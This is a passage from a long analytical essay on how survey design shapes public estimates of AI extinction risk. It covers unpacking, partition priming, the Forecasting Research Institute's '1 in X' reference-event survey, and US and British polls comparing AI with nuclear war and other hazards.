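The percentages people give can still change when they compare two events, for a reason unrelated to this bias. Fox and Levav describe a study with Payne in which people estimated the chance that teams would qualify for a national college basketball tournament. One team had won more of its games, while another had a better rating on an index that depends heavily on the strength of a team's opponents. When separate groups judged one team each, the average probability was slightly higher for the team with more wins. People who judged both teams thought the one with the better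 rating was significantly more likely to qualify.

This resembles the salary study with the KY programmers, since few people know what a given rating means until they see another. It is also more relevant to AI than the bets on colored chips, because people stated probabilities and the study varied whether they judged one event or two. However, we can't predict from it whether people would judge AI risk as higher or lower, because that would depend on which facts about AI and nuclear war they find hard to judge without a comparison.

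### What comes to mind

People often judge how common or likely something is by how easily they can think of examples, a shortcut that psychologists call availability. *The Bayesian Sampler* gives a standard example. People wrongly think that a word is more likely to begin with k than to have k as its third letter, because they can search memory more easily by first letter. The shortcut is usually sensible, since common things tend to be easier to recall, but it misleads people when something is memorable for another reason.

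The best-known evidence about hazards is *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), in which Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues asked Americans to estimate how many people died each year from each of 41 causes. Participants overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones. They also tended to give higher estimates for dramatic causes than for undramatic ones that killed about as many people. Their average estimate for tornadoes was a little higher than for asthma, though asthma killed about 20 times as many people. Availability is a plausible reason, because asthma deaths, unlike tornadoes, usually don't make the news.

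Lichtenstein and colleagues could compare the answers with death records. Nobody can do this for human extinction, so a finding that people rate nuclear war above AI can't show which of the two they are overestimating. Availability also doesn't clearly raise estimates for nuclear war more than for AI. People can recall Hiroshima and the Cold War, but they can also recall films in which machines turn on their makers, and a vivid story might raise their estimate of the risk from AI even if they know it is fiction.

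Availability should matter most in free recall, where people can mention only the hazards that come to mind. A list removes this obstacle by naming every hazard, so AI might rank higher on a list than in free recall for a reason unrelated to how likely people think it is. But naming hazards also changes the descriptions people are judging, which, according to support theory, can change the probabilities they assign.

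### Splitting a hazard into parts

*The Bayesian Sampler* also describes a study in which people estimated how many words in four pages of a novel fitted a pattern. They gave higher estimates for seven-letter words ending in "ing" than for seven-letter words with n as the sixth letter. The first group can't be larger, because every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has n as its sixth letter. The ending "ing" makes the words easier to think of.

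Tversky and Koehler found a similar effect for probabilities. Describing an event by its parts, which they call unpacking, raises its judged probability. Suppose the evidence that comes to mind gives "AI causes human extinction" a support of 10 and "AI does not cause human extinction" a support of 90, so the judged probability of extinction is 10%. If the question instead mentions extinction from misuse of AI, an accident with AI, or loss of control over AI, each part might bring its own evidence to mind, with supports of 6, 5 and 7. These add up to 18, so the judged probability rises to 18 / (18 + 90), or about 17%, even though the original phrase already covered all three parts.

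People can also judge each part separately, and their estimates then tend to add up to more than the whole. *Medicine in words and numbers* reports a survey in which participants read descriptions of patients and judged how likely each possible diagnosis was. Some saw two named diagnoses and an "other" option, while the rest saw a longer list that replaced "other" with specific diagnoses. Only one diagnosis could be right, so the probabilities should have added up to 100%. The totals exceeded 100% with both lists, and by more with the longer one. This happened whether people answered in words or in numbers.

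Reminding people of new possibilities may not be the only reason. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* presents a model in which people imagine N cases, count how many contain the event, and then adjust the result toward 50% because they have imagined only a few. A number α sets the strength of the adjustment. If someone judges M parts of an event, the parts will exceed the whole by an average of

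(M − 1) × α / (N + 2α)

With 18 imagined cases and an α of 1, each additional part adds 5 percentage points to the total. Someone who never imagines AI causing extinction would still give it 5% as a single hazard, but 15% in total if they judged misuse, accident and loss of control separately. A pollster who adds up estimates for several AI scenarios could therefore get a high total from people who think each one is nearly impossible.

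Unpacking the alternative instead lowers the judged probability of the event, so listing other hazards can fairly directly lower the probability people give for AI. For example, people might be asked to assume that humanity has gone extinct and to estimate the chance that AI was the cause rather than something else. If AI has a support of 10 and "something else" has a support of 30, the answer is 25%. If the question replaces "something else" with nuclear war, a pandemic, climate change and an asteroid, their combined support might be 60, which lowers the answer for AI to about 14% even though people's evidence about AI hasn't changed.

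This argument depends on the other hazards being alternatives to AI. If the question is "What is the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100?", the alternative is that AI doesn't cause it, which includes humanity surviving. Listing ways people might prevent a disaster, such as safety research and regulation, would unpack this alternative and should lower the estimate. Listing other causes of extinction may not have much effect.

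### Starting from equal shares

Splitting up the possibilities can change people's starting point even when it brings no new evidence to mind. *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Fox and Rottenstreich, 2003) compared two ways of asking about the weather. One asked how likely Sunday was to be hotter than every other day of the coming week. This suggests two possibilities, that Sunday will be hotter or that it won't, so someone who knows nothing might start at 1/2. The other asked how likely it was that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday. This suggests seven possibilities, one for each day, so the same person might start at 1/7. Both questions are about the same event, but people's judgments were biased toward the starting point the wording suggested.

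Psychologists call this partition dependence because the answer depends on how the question divides up the possibilities. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, suggest that people begin by giving each listed possibility an equal probability and then adjust too little for what they know. In their five studies, the bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it.

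Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated most of Fox and Rottenstreich's studies with 603 Americans online. They randomly gave people wording that suggested either two possibilities or several:

| Event | Equal share, two-way wording | Equal share, other wording | Average answer, two-way wording | Average answer, other wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
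| Sunday is the hottest day | 50% | 14% | 31.9% | 26.7% |
| A named team wins a lacrosse title | 50% | 14% | 27.7% | 25.1% |
| One of 30 stocks rises the most | 50% | 3% | 19.8% | 18.0% |
| The warmest day is a weekday | 50% | 71% | 56.8% | 66.9% |
| A job applicant gets an offer | 50% | 10% | 59.9% | 47.5% |

People gave higher answers to the weekday question when the wording listed more possibilities, as partition dependence predicts, since five of the seven days are weekdays. If such wording simply made people cautious, their answers should have fallen. The wording also changed answers to the applicant question by more than 12 percentage points, even though people had read part of a recommendation letter and knew that 10 of 100 applicants would get offers.

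The evidence for the other effects was weaker. The lacrosse difference was statistically significant on only one of two tests, the stock difference on neither, and most effects were smaller than in the original studies. Ding and Feldman also found no effect on bets. Fox and Rottenstreich had offered people $10 for certain or $50 if a particular stock rose the most, and 23% took the risk with the two-way wording, compared with 11% with the other wording. In the replication, 21% took it with the two-way wording and 24% with the other, although participants could not receive money for their choices.

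In the question about stocks, even people whose wording suggested 30 possibilities gave an average of 18%, several times an equal share. The median was only 5%, so some very high answers must have raised the average. An unlikely event can therefore get a high average estimate without a two-way question, and this probably applies to extinction as well.

### AI as one of nine, one of five, or one of two

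*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* treats a judged probability as a weighted combination of what a person's evidence supports and an equal share of the possibilities. Take someone who is asked to assume that humanity has gone extinct and to say how likely it is that AI was the cause. On their evidence the answer is 5%, and they think no other technology could have done it. If they give their evidence a weight of 0.8 and the equal share a weight of 0.2, the way a survey lists the causes has a large effect:

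| How the survey lists the causes | Equal share for AI | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI, or anything else | 50% | 14.0% |
| AI as one of nine causes | 11.1% | 6.2% |
| Technology as one of five causes | 20% | 8.0% |
| AI as three of eleven causes: misuse, accident, loss of control | 27.3% | 9.5% |

In the last row, the survey replaces AI with three kinds of AI disaster and keeps the other eight causes. AI's total share rises because it takes up more of the list, and the equal share for each of the other causes falls from 11.1% to 9.1%. The weights are invented, so the 14% and the 6.2% don't explain the 2023 polls. But the example shows that a person can give a higher number for AI alone than for AI on a list without learning anything or changing their mind.

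The equal share of 11% applies only when people divide 100% among nine causes that can't overlap. In YouGov's question about nine possible causes, people rated each cause on its own, and the ratings didn't have to add up to 100%. They may have treated each cause as a separate question with two possible answers, in which case the length of the list would have little effect on their starting point. If the option "humanity does not go extinct" were added to a list that must total 100%, the equal share would fall to 10% for each of the ten options.

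Starting from equal shares also can't explain why only about 4% of Americans picked AI as the most likely cause in 2023. It should have raised the number, since an equal share of a short list would be well above 4%. Familiarity bias could have lowered it. The two effects may often work against each other when people compare AI with better-known hazards, and their net effect could depend on whether people have to choose one hazard or divide up 100%.

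Fox and Clemen's finding about knowledge also suggests that if people know less about extinction from AI than about extinction from nuclear war, their estimates for AI should depend more on how many other categories the question lists. Pollsters could test this by randomizing the length of the list and checking whether the AI estimate changes more than the nuclear one.

*Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports two studies in which people gave a range of probabilities instead of a single one, and the lowest and highest values still depended on how the possibilities were divided into categories. A pollster who asks for ranges to find out how ambiguous people think AI risk is should therefore give every group of respondents the same categories.

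It is unclear whether the way hazards are grouped changes what people believe or only what they report. *Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting* (2025) models a person who has a stable underlying belief and wants to report something close to it, but may also prefer to stay noncommittal, which makes the reported probabilities more equal. If this is right, researchers could in principle infer the underlying belief from the answers. But if people form their beliefs while answering, there may be no earlier belief to recover.

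### Nuclear war with state collapse, AI with disinformation

Grouping can also hide what people think about AI altogether. Billet, White and colleagues (2026), in *End of world beliefs are common, diverse*, surveyed 1,409 Americans about how they expect the world to end and how they respond to global risks. Nearly a third thought the world would end in their lifetime. The researchers sorted the risks into five groups, for which DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) gives examples:

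- economic, such as supply chain collapse and a debt crisis
- environmental, such as natural disasters and failure to limit climate change
- geopolitical, such as nuclear war and the collapse of nation states
- societal, such as a global pandemic and the erosion of social cohesion
- technological, such as AI and disinformation

In *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, Petrova (2026) reports that the researchers randomly assigned each participant to one group of risks. Participants rated how severe the group was and how much of its harm they could tolerate, and said whether they would support extreme measures against it, such as martial law. This was close to separate evaluation, except that participants judged a whole group rather than a single hazard. DW reports that participants saw a list of all five groups. If so, they may have had the other groups in mind.

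People who rate technological risk as severe might be thinking of false stories on social media, and people who rate geopolitical risk as severe might be thinking of failed states. A difference between the two ratings therefore can't show whether Americans consider AI more dangerous than nuclear war. Billet and colleagues designed the study to find out how beliefs about the end of the world relate to people's responses to risk, so this isn't a flaw in it.

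Support theory doesn't clearly predict how the grouping affected the ratings, because participants rated severity instead of likelihood. Disinformation could have raised the rating by giving people another reason to worry about technology. But if people average the hazards in a group, a milder hazard could have lowered it. A researcher could test this by randomly assigning people to rate AI, disinformation or the two together on the same scale, and doing the same with nuclear war and the collapse of states.

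## Reference events and response scales

People's estimates of AI risk can fall by several orders of magnitude when the answer format changes and a few everyday odds appear beside the question. The main evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make forecasts more accurate. It surveyed a group of college graduates, whose median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 2%. When it asked people from the same group using a different answer format and showed them everyday odds, the median was 1 in 30 million.

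### The "1 in X" survey

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a tournament in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated the chances of various disasters. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate short-term forecasts. FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* summarizes their answers. FRI also put some of the questions to 912 college graduates, who came largely from the UK and the US according to Williams, who wrote about the results with FRI. Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, discusses this survey in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Harris 2024, *#200*).

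The graduates first gave their estimates as percentages. In a follow-up, FRI showed people from the same sample ten reference events with their probabilities. These included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" for each risk.

| Risk by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X" | Size of the drop |
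|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
| Human extinction from AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |

Both medians fell by nearly six orders of magnitude. Estimates of catastrophe, which FRI defined as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, were also much lower.

A drop this large would change almost any policy argument that used the numbers. With a world population of 8 billion, a 2% chance of extinction amounts to 160 million expected deaths (the population multiplied by the probability), while a 1 in 30 million chance amounts to about 270. A government that compared costs and benefits might spend enormous sums to remove the first risk and very little to remove the second.

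The ratio between the two medians changed much less. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes when people gave percentages, and 50% when they filled in "1 in X". People may judge how AI compares with other dangers more consistently than they judge how likely any of them is.

But the ratio of two medians can differ from the median of individual ratios. Suppose three people put the chance of extinction from AI at 2%, 0.5% and 9%, and the chance of extinction from any cause at 2%, 5% and 10%, respectively. The medians are 2% and 5%, as in FRI's survey, so their ratio is 40%. But the first person attributes all of the risk to AI, the second 10% and the third 90%, so the median share is 90%. To find out whether people's views of AI's share were stable, someone would have to calculate the share for each respondent in both surveys.

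### Four changes at once

Several things differed between the first survey and the follow-up:

- People wrote "1 in X" instead of a percentage.
- They saw reference events before they answered.
- The reference events were skewed toward rare ones, so people had just read some very small probabilities.
- They had already answered the questions once, and some may have taken the second request as a hint that their first answers were wrong.

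Because people came from the same sample, a difference between two populations can't explain the drop. But any of the four changes could have contributed, and the published medians can't show how much each one mattered.

The survey also can't show how people judge AI risk when they compare it with familiar catastrophes. Respondents estimated other extinction risks, but they did so in both surveys, and FRI didn't give them a probability for nuclear war or a pandemic to compare with AI. The list gave the odds of everyday events. If it had included nuclear war at, say, 1 in 1,000, people might have placed AI near that number instead of near the odds of becoming president.

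### Anchoring on the examples

Anchoring is people's tendency to give an answer too close to a number they have just seen. Someone who has read "1 in 10 million" might start there and raise their estimate until it seems plausible. If they had started from 1 in 2 and worked down, they might have stopped at a much higher number.

FRI has some evidence that the examples mattered. It later showed members of the public a list without the lowest probabilities, and Karger says that several chose the lowest number that was left. These people may be bad at judging small probabilities, or they may only mean that the risk is very low. Either way, their answers depend on where the list ends. If the rarest event on a list changed from a newborn becoming president to a death from lightning, their estimates would rise 33-fold without any change in what they believed about AI.

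Ordinary anchoring probably isn't the whole explanation, though, because it usually moves an answer only part of the way toward the anchor. Suppose someone firmly believed that the chance of extinction from AI was 2%, and the presidency example pulled them halfway toward 1 in 10 million on a logarithmic scale. They would answer about 1 in 22,000. Even someone pulled the whole way would answer 1 in 10 million, which is three times the median of 1 in 30 million. Unless the list included much rarer events, anchoring alone can't turn a settled belief of 2% into the median answer. Many respondents may have had no settled belief, only an impression that extinction from AI was very unlikely, and looked for a number to express it.

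Karger suspects that people who give a low percentage often don't distinguish 2% from 1 in 300,000. For example, he paraphrases an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she had to be an optimist about AI and put the chance of extinction at about 15%. The median in Rethink Priorities' 2023 poll was also 15%, so some respondents who gave that figure may have meant it as a low number too.

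If so, reference events could help people express what they think. A 2% chance of extinction is 6,000 times FRI's figure for the chance of dying from lightning. Someone who noticed this might decide that 2% was far too high, or that AI really was that much more dangerous than lightning. If the chance is 1 in 30 million, a newborn is three times as likely to become president as AI is to end humanity, which also seems odd. The examples give people a better feel for the scale but no information about AI.

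### Percentages for elections and odds for lotteries

Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement disagreed about the cause. One called the result very strong evidence of anchoring and thought anchoring affected both surveys, because people asked for a percentage may anchor on the range from 1 to 99. Another expected the many low-probability examples to have a larger effect than the switch from percentages to odds, and offered to bet on it.

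One reader argued for the switch on the grounds that people use percentages and odds for different things. They mostly see percentages for events like elections, where the chances might run from 5% to 95%, and odds for things like winning the lottery. To this reader, 0.1% sounds low and "1 in a thousand" sounds high, even though they are equal. People who think extinction from AI is possible but extremely unlikely might then write 1% when asked for a percentage and 1 in 10 million when asked for odds. One commenter suggested testing this by giving rare examples as percentages to one group and common examples as odds to another.

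The percentage format didn't stop people from giving tiny numbers. In the first survey, the public's median estimate for extinction from AI by 2030 was 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000. Since many respondents were willing to use decimals, at least for a date only a few years away, the format can't have forced the estimate for 2100 up to 2%, though it may have encouraged higher answers.

Percentage answers also tend to cluster at 1%, a convenient way to write "very unlikely", and at 50%, which people may choose when they don't know. If 80 people answer 1% and 20 people who don't know answer 50%, the median is 1% and the mean is 10.8%, although nobody in the group thinks the chance is near 10.8%. A reference list might discourage answers of 50%, since someone who sees "1 in 2" beside a coin toss may realize that they don't think extinction is that likely.

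Verbal response categories avoid false precision but can hide even larger differences between respondents' estimates. *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* cites an earlier Rethink Priorities survey in which an estimated 66% of Americans thought extinction from AI was "not at all likely". Someone who thinks the chance is 1 in 1,000 and someone who thinks it is 1 in a billion could both have chosen that answer.

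### Reading a number and producing one

Schneider, Kerr and colleagues (2023) report in *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* that people generally find a risk less likely when they read it as "5%" than as "1 in 20 people". FRI's respondents gave far lower estimates when they answered in odds, although this finding might suggest that they would give higher ones.

The two findings are compatible, because reading a number and producing one are different tasks. If "2%" and "1 in 200" feel equally unlikely to someone, "1 in 50" will seem riskier to them than "2%", although the two are equal. If extinction feels that unlikely to them, they will write 2% when asked for a percentage and 1 in 200 when asked for a "1 in X" figure. A format that makes a given risk look larger to readers can therefore produce smaller estimates from people who choose the number themselves.

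This could explain a drop in the estimates, but hardly one so large. In the example, the switch lowers the estimate by a factor of four. For the switch to produce the whole drop in FRI's survey, "2%" would have to feel as unlikely to respondents as "1 in 30 million".

The "1 in X" format can also confuse people. Schneider and colleagues advise against asking readers to compare odds with different denominators, because some people think 1 in 700 is more likely than 1 in 500, since 700 is the larger number. Someone who made the same mistake on FRI's question might write a very large X to express great concern. An ordered list of examples should make this mistake less likely, but a pollster could check for it by asking people afterward which of two of their answers describes the greater risk.

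People can judge the same probability differently depending on how it is worded. They find "10 in 200" riskier than "1 in 20", apparently because 10 is larger than 1. So a question that asked how many of 10 million worlds like ours would end in extinction might get different answers from one that asked for odds of "1 in X", though both allow very small probabilities. Schneider and colleagues suggest giving readers the same figure in more than one format. Pollsters could adapt this by converting each answer, so that someone who types 2% sees "1 in 50" and can change it.

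Researchers don't agree on which format people understand best. *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014) describes a study by Joslyn and Nichols in which people understood a weather forecast better as a probability than as a frequency, contrary to earlier research. It also describes an experiment in which people decided whether to issue a warning for winds above 20 knots. They made few errors when given the probability of winds above 20 knots and far more when given the probability of winds below 20 knots, although either number implies the other. Matching the forecast to the decision made a much larger difference than the choice between a probability and a frequency.

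There is less evidence about how people produce numbers, but some of it fits FRI's result. *Effects of a relative-frequency elicitation question on likelihood judgment accuracy* reports three experiments in which college students answered 40 two-option general-knowledge questions. Some then gave the probability that they had chosen correctly. Others estimated how many they would get right out of 100 questions about which they felt equally certain. The second group tended to give lower and less scattered numbers, and expressed complete certainty less often.

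These students produced their own numbers and saw no list of rare events, so the wording alone can lower people's estimates. However, they were judging their own knowledge, and a pure guess had a 50% chance of being right. Their answers can't show how people choose between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 million. "Out of 100" also has the same lower limit as a whole percentage, so the result is evidence about thinking in frequencies rather than about the "1 in X" scale.

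### Whether experts would change their answers

If the public's answers depend this much on the question, experts' answers might too. An FRI employee, replying to the comments in a personal capacity, said that the size of the effect had surprised the team but that the effect was probably smaller among the tournament's participants. Most of the experts had already formed considered views on these risks, and superforecasters should be more used to thinking in probabilities than educated members of the public.

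The reader who had raised the issue agreed, but pointed out that a much smaller effect could still be huge. Suppose the new format lowered the superforecasters' estimates by three orders of magnitude and the experts' by four. Their median estimates of extinction from AI would fall from 0.38% and 3% to about 1 in 260,000 and 1 in 330,000. The groups' disagreement about AI, one of the tournament's main findings, would almost disappear, and the superforecasters would be slightly more worried than the experts. These drops are hypothetical. FRI had not yet tried the method on either group when Karger spoke to Rodriguez and Harris in September 2024.

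Experts can find response scales difficult to use, even within their own field. In *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013), experts on esophageal cancer marked probabilities on a line labeled only 0, 0.5 and 1. They were uncomfortable with having so few labels to go by, and when they put several marks on the line, they seemed to space them out to look neat. Expressing the probabilities as frequencies didn't solve the problem, because the disease is rare in the Netherlands and the experts found it hard or impossible to picture a hundred patients with a particular set of characteristics. Imagining a hundred worlds with advanced AI is presumably no easier.

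The experts also tried comparing the medical events with lotteries, where the chance of winning is known. This is closer to FRI's reference events, but the lotteries often involved rare or unethical situations that the experts struggled to imagine. The method also took too long for the thousands of probabilities the project needed. FRI's list is much quicker to use, but people still have to decide whether extinction is more or less likely than a death from lightning. If they have little idea, a precise figure for lightning may not help much.

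### Practicing on risks with known answers

Karger says that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". Morris (2023) explains one difficulty in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post written with FRI about its plans. People usually treat a very unlikely event as if it had no chance of happening, but they give it too much weight when asked to think about it. Asking people about extinction in a survey could therefore raise their estimates of it.

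Morris considers the possibility that forecasters can't tell a 0.001% chance from a 0.000001% chance, which is a thousand times smaller. Some advocates of the precautionary principle argue that society should then treat the smaller estimate of a catastrophic risk as if it were the larger one. Stan Pinsent, who commented on the post, thought that people were much more likely to say 0.001% when they meant 0.000001% than the other way round, because they rarely think about such unlikely events. If he is right, reported estimates of tiny risks are more often too high than too low, which weakens the precautionary argument.

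*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes existential risk as a subject with slow feedback on accuracy, so researchers can't settle this question by checking forecasts of extinction. FRI therefore planned to test people on questions with known answers, including events in simulated worlds, and to check whether their judgments of very unlikely events contradicted one another. It also planned to try asking people whether a risk is higher or lower than a comparison such as lightning, before or instead of asking for a number. Pinsent suggested having people first choose an order of magnitude, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then narrow it down.

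Karger demonstrated a reference event on Rodriguez during the interview. He asked her for the chance that a person in the US dies from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed below 1 in a million. After he told her that the chance of being killed by lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she reasoned that deadly stings were probably more common and changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. The correct answer is around 1 in 50,000.

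Here a reference event made an estimate of a rare event *higher* and more accurate. Rodriguez's second answer was higher than both her first guess and the lightning figure, so it wasn't a compromise between them. She started from the lightning figure and added something she knew about allergies. This is only one person's answer, and Karger said he didn't know whether reference events improve estimates on average. It also isn't clear what knowledge people could add when they compare lightning with AI.

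A risk ladder is a list of risks ordered by likelihood, with a number for each. *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood* notes that earlier researchers had systematically studied ladders only for telling people about risks, not for finding out what people believe. Its three studies test whether ladders make people's estimates more consistent, more valid and more accurate on average. FRI's survey provides little evidence on any of these questions. People gave very different answers on its two scales, but they had a ladder for only one. Their answers might have been much closer if they had seen the same ladder beside both.

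Goldstein and Rothschild (2014), in *Lay understanding of probability distributions*, also controlled the information people saw so that the right answers could be calculated. They found that ordinary people's intuitions could be highly accurate, but that this depended strongly on how the researchers asked for them. Crosetto, Filippin and colleagues (2020) found that people can report probabilities that are too concentrated around the middle, which understates how often extreme outcomes occur. We therefore can't assume that people exaggerate every small probability.

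By September 2024, FRI had begun a large experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, on low and moderate probabilities. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking produced more accurate forecasts of unlikely events than others. Karger didn't say which, and warned that the finding might not hold up as more people took part.

A method that works well for lightning and bee stings might still fail for AI, because extinction has no base rate, unlike those hazards. Karger hopes to partly address this with intermediate questions, such as the chance that a random person will be killed by lightning 50 years from now. The base rate is still relevant, but people also have to consider how technology might change it.

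## How likely the public thinks AI extinction is, by type of question

In September 2026, 78% of Americans told pollsters there was at least some risk of AI destroying humanity. In two US surveys a year earlier, which let people pick up to three likely causes of extinction from a list, only 16% chose AI in one and 12% in the other. Americans may have grown more worried between these surveys, but a similar gap appeared in 2023, before most of the recent advances in AI.

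Surveys from before 2025 are useful here because pollsters asked about AI in several different ways within a few months. These surveys can't show what people think now.

### Questions about AI alone

In April 2023, Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 US adults how likely AI was to cause human extinction within the next 10 years and within the next 50. People answered in words, and the most common answer was "not at all likely". 9% thought extinction was at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years.

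Rethink Priorities later reported that 66% answered "not at all likely", but didn't give the question's time frame. The figure probably comes from the 10-year question, in which case 25% chose "slightly likely". If it comes from the 50-year question, 12% chose "slightly likely".

In June 2023, a new sample of 2,407 adults estimated the percentage likelihood that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 15%, the mean was 26%, and the most common answer was about 1%. An estimated 13% of the population would answer exactly zero. Rethink Priorities warned against summarizing such uneven answers with one number, and said that people who give a percentage may not understand well what it implies.

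The time limits could explain why two thirds of Americans found extinction "not at all likely" when half put the chance at 15% or more. If the risk is the same every year, a 15% chance by 2100 means about a 2% chance in the first 10 years and a 10% chance in the first 50. Someone could reasonably call a 2% chance "not at all likely".

The polling company Public First conducted the most recent poll about AI alone, surveying 2,064 US adults online for *Politico* on September 13–15, 2026. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports that another 22% saw a very small risk or none. Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026),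 a Chinese-language report from a Russian state news agency, splits that group into 15% who saw a small risk and 7% who saw none. In total, 78% saw at least a small risk.

That total may not be a large change from 2023, since few people completely ruled out extinction from AI in either year. If 13% of Americans would have answered zero in June 2023, 87% would have given AI at least some chance of causing extinction. In 2026, about 92% of those who answered the question saw some risk, while about 15% of people didn't answer.

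The 63% who saw at least a moderate risk are better evidence of serious concern, but we can't compare them directly with the 9% or 22% who thought extinction "moderately likely" in 2023, because "risk" can cover how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it is. A surgeon might call a 1% chance of death a significant risk but wouldn't call death moderately likely. Press reports of the *Politico* poll also mention no time limit, so some people may have been thinking of the distant future.

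The poll also took place during an unusual week for AI news. Landymore reports that an Anthropic researcher had just quit and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the leading US companies to cooperate on slowing AI development, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman had endorsed the idea. Some of the concern may fade with the headlines, but a single poll can't measure how much.

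### One pick or three

The April 2023 survey also included a forced choice: "Which of the following do you think is most likely to cause human extinction?" Nuclear war came first with 42%, followed by climate change with 27%, an asteroid with 9%, a pandemic with 8% and AI with 4%.

YouGov's version lets people choose more than one cause. It asks which causes, "if any", they think are "the most likely to cause human extinction", and allows up to three picks. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) used this wording with 1,128 US adults on August 14–16, 2025:

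| Cause | One pick, April 2023 | Up to three picks, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 42% | 55% |
| Climate change | 27% | 34% |
| Asteroid | 9% | 22% |
| Pandemic | 8% | 26% |
| AI | 4% | 16% |

The figure for nuclear war is less than a third higher, while the figure for a pandemic is more than three times as high and the one for AI is four times as high. Fear of AI had probably grown by 2025, but it's hard to see why fear of pandemics would have tripled, so letting people pick more than one cause probably explains much of the difference. Many people seem to consider pandemics and AI the second or third most likely cause of extinction.

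YouGov's *The Rapture* (2025) repeated the question with 1,101 adults on September 25–27, 2025. In it, 12% picked AI and 51% picked nuclear war. Most of the other published questions were about the biblical end of the world, which might have changed what people had in mind. However, the share picking a religious apocalypse rose only two points, from 12% to 14%, and AI's four-point fall is about as large as chance alone could produce.

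### The British series and the invasion of Ukraine

YouGov has asked the three-pick question in Britain since 2016, when Christian Today's *One in four Brits expect an apocalyptic disaster in their lifetime* gives the sample as 1,745 people. YouGov found nuclear war in first place that year too. YouGov (2023) reports that AI rose from 5% in 2016 to 17% in 2023, with nearly all of the increase coming after early 2022:

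| British survey | Nuclear war | Climate change | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 38% | 31% | 5% |
| January 2022 | 43% | 42% | 7% |
| 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine | 61% | 41% | 7% |
| 2023 | 55% | 38% | 17% |

The 2022 surveys show that this format can detect a rise in one cause without a fall in the others. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the share of Britons who picked nuclear war rose by 18 points, while YouGov found the other causes effectively unchanged. This was possible because many people had not used all their picks, so they could add nuclear war without dropping another cause. In the January figures from YouGov (2022), which surveyed 1,747 adults, the percentages for all the causes add up to 203%, and 14% of people answered "don't know". Those who named a cause therefore picked about 2.4 on average.

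If YouGov had let people pick only one cause, the extra 18 points would have had to come from other causes or from people who previously didn't know. Climate change's share might have dropped sharply even if nobody had become less worried about it.

But the three-pick format doesn't record how much more likely people thought nuclear war had become. Someone who had already picked it in January could have decided after the invasion that it was ten times as likely and still given the same answer. Similarly, a person who raises their estimate for AI from 1% to 10% won't pick it if they still think three other causes are more likely.

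Picking a cause of extinction also doesn't mean that someone expects extinction. In January 2022, only 9% of Britons thought an extinction event was likely in their lifetime, and 23% thought humans would never die out. Only 14% answered "don't know" when asked for causes, so at least 9% must have picked a cause even though they thought humans would never die out. Those people could only have been guessing what would end humanity if something did.

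Between 2022 and 2023, AI's share more than doubled, yet Britons became no more likely to expect extinction in their lifetime. Perhaps people ranked AI higher among possible causes without becoming more pessimistic overall. Or they may have thought AI added a real risk, but one too small or too distant to make extinction "likely" in their lifetime.

A separate question in the same surveys suggests that people's picks for likely causes of extinction missed a good deal of concern about AI. In January 2022, 43% of Britons wanted the government to have contingency plans for robots and AI, although only 7% picked AI as a likely cause of extinction. By 2023, 64% wanted such plans. People could support plans for every hazard on the list, so they didn't have to choose AI over another hazard. But it can be sensible to plan for something unlikely, and AI might also threaten people without causing extinction.

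The next available British survey polled 2,225 adults on January 20–21, 2025 (Field, 2025, *Likelihood of various human extinction events*). About two thirds picked nuclear war, Shawcroft reports for the London branch of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament in *UK Public Opinion says Nuclear War is Biggest Threat of Extinction*. Shawcroft gives no figure for AI. The figure for nuclear war was still high three years after its jump in 2022, which suggests that the jump wasn't just a brief reaction to the news.

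### Naming causes without a list

Free recall removes the list altogether. From July 31 to August 2, 2024, Elsey and Moss asked 1,452 British adults for "three things that you think would be most likely to lead to" human extinction in the next 100 years. An AI model sorted the answers into categories, and the researchers checked its work by hand. Their results differ from those of YouGov's list a year earlier:

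| Cause | Picked from a list, 2023 | Named without a list, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war (2024: nuclear and other mass-destruction weapons) | 55% | 42% |
| Climate change | 38% | 58% |
| Pandemics | 29% | 37% |
| Asteroids (2024: all cosmic events) | 20% | 25% |
| AI | 17% | 9% |

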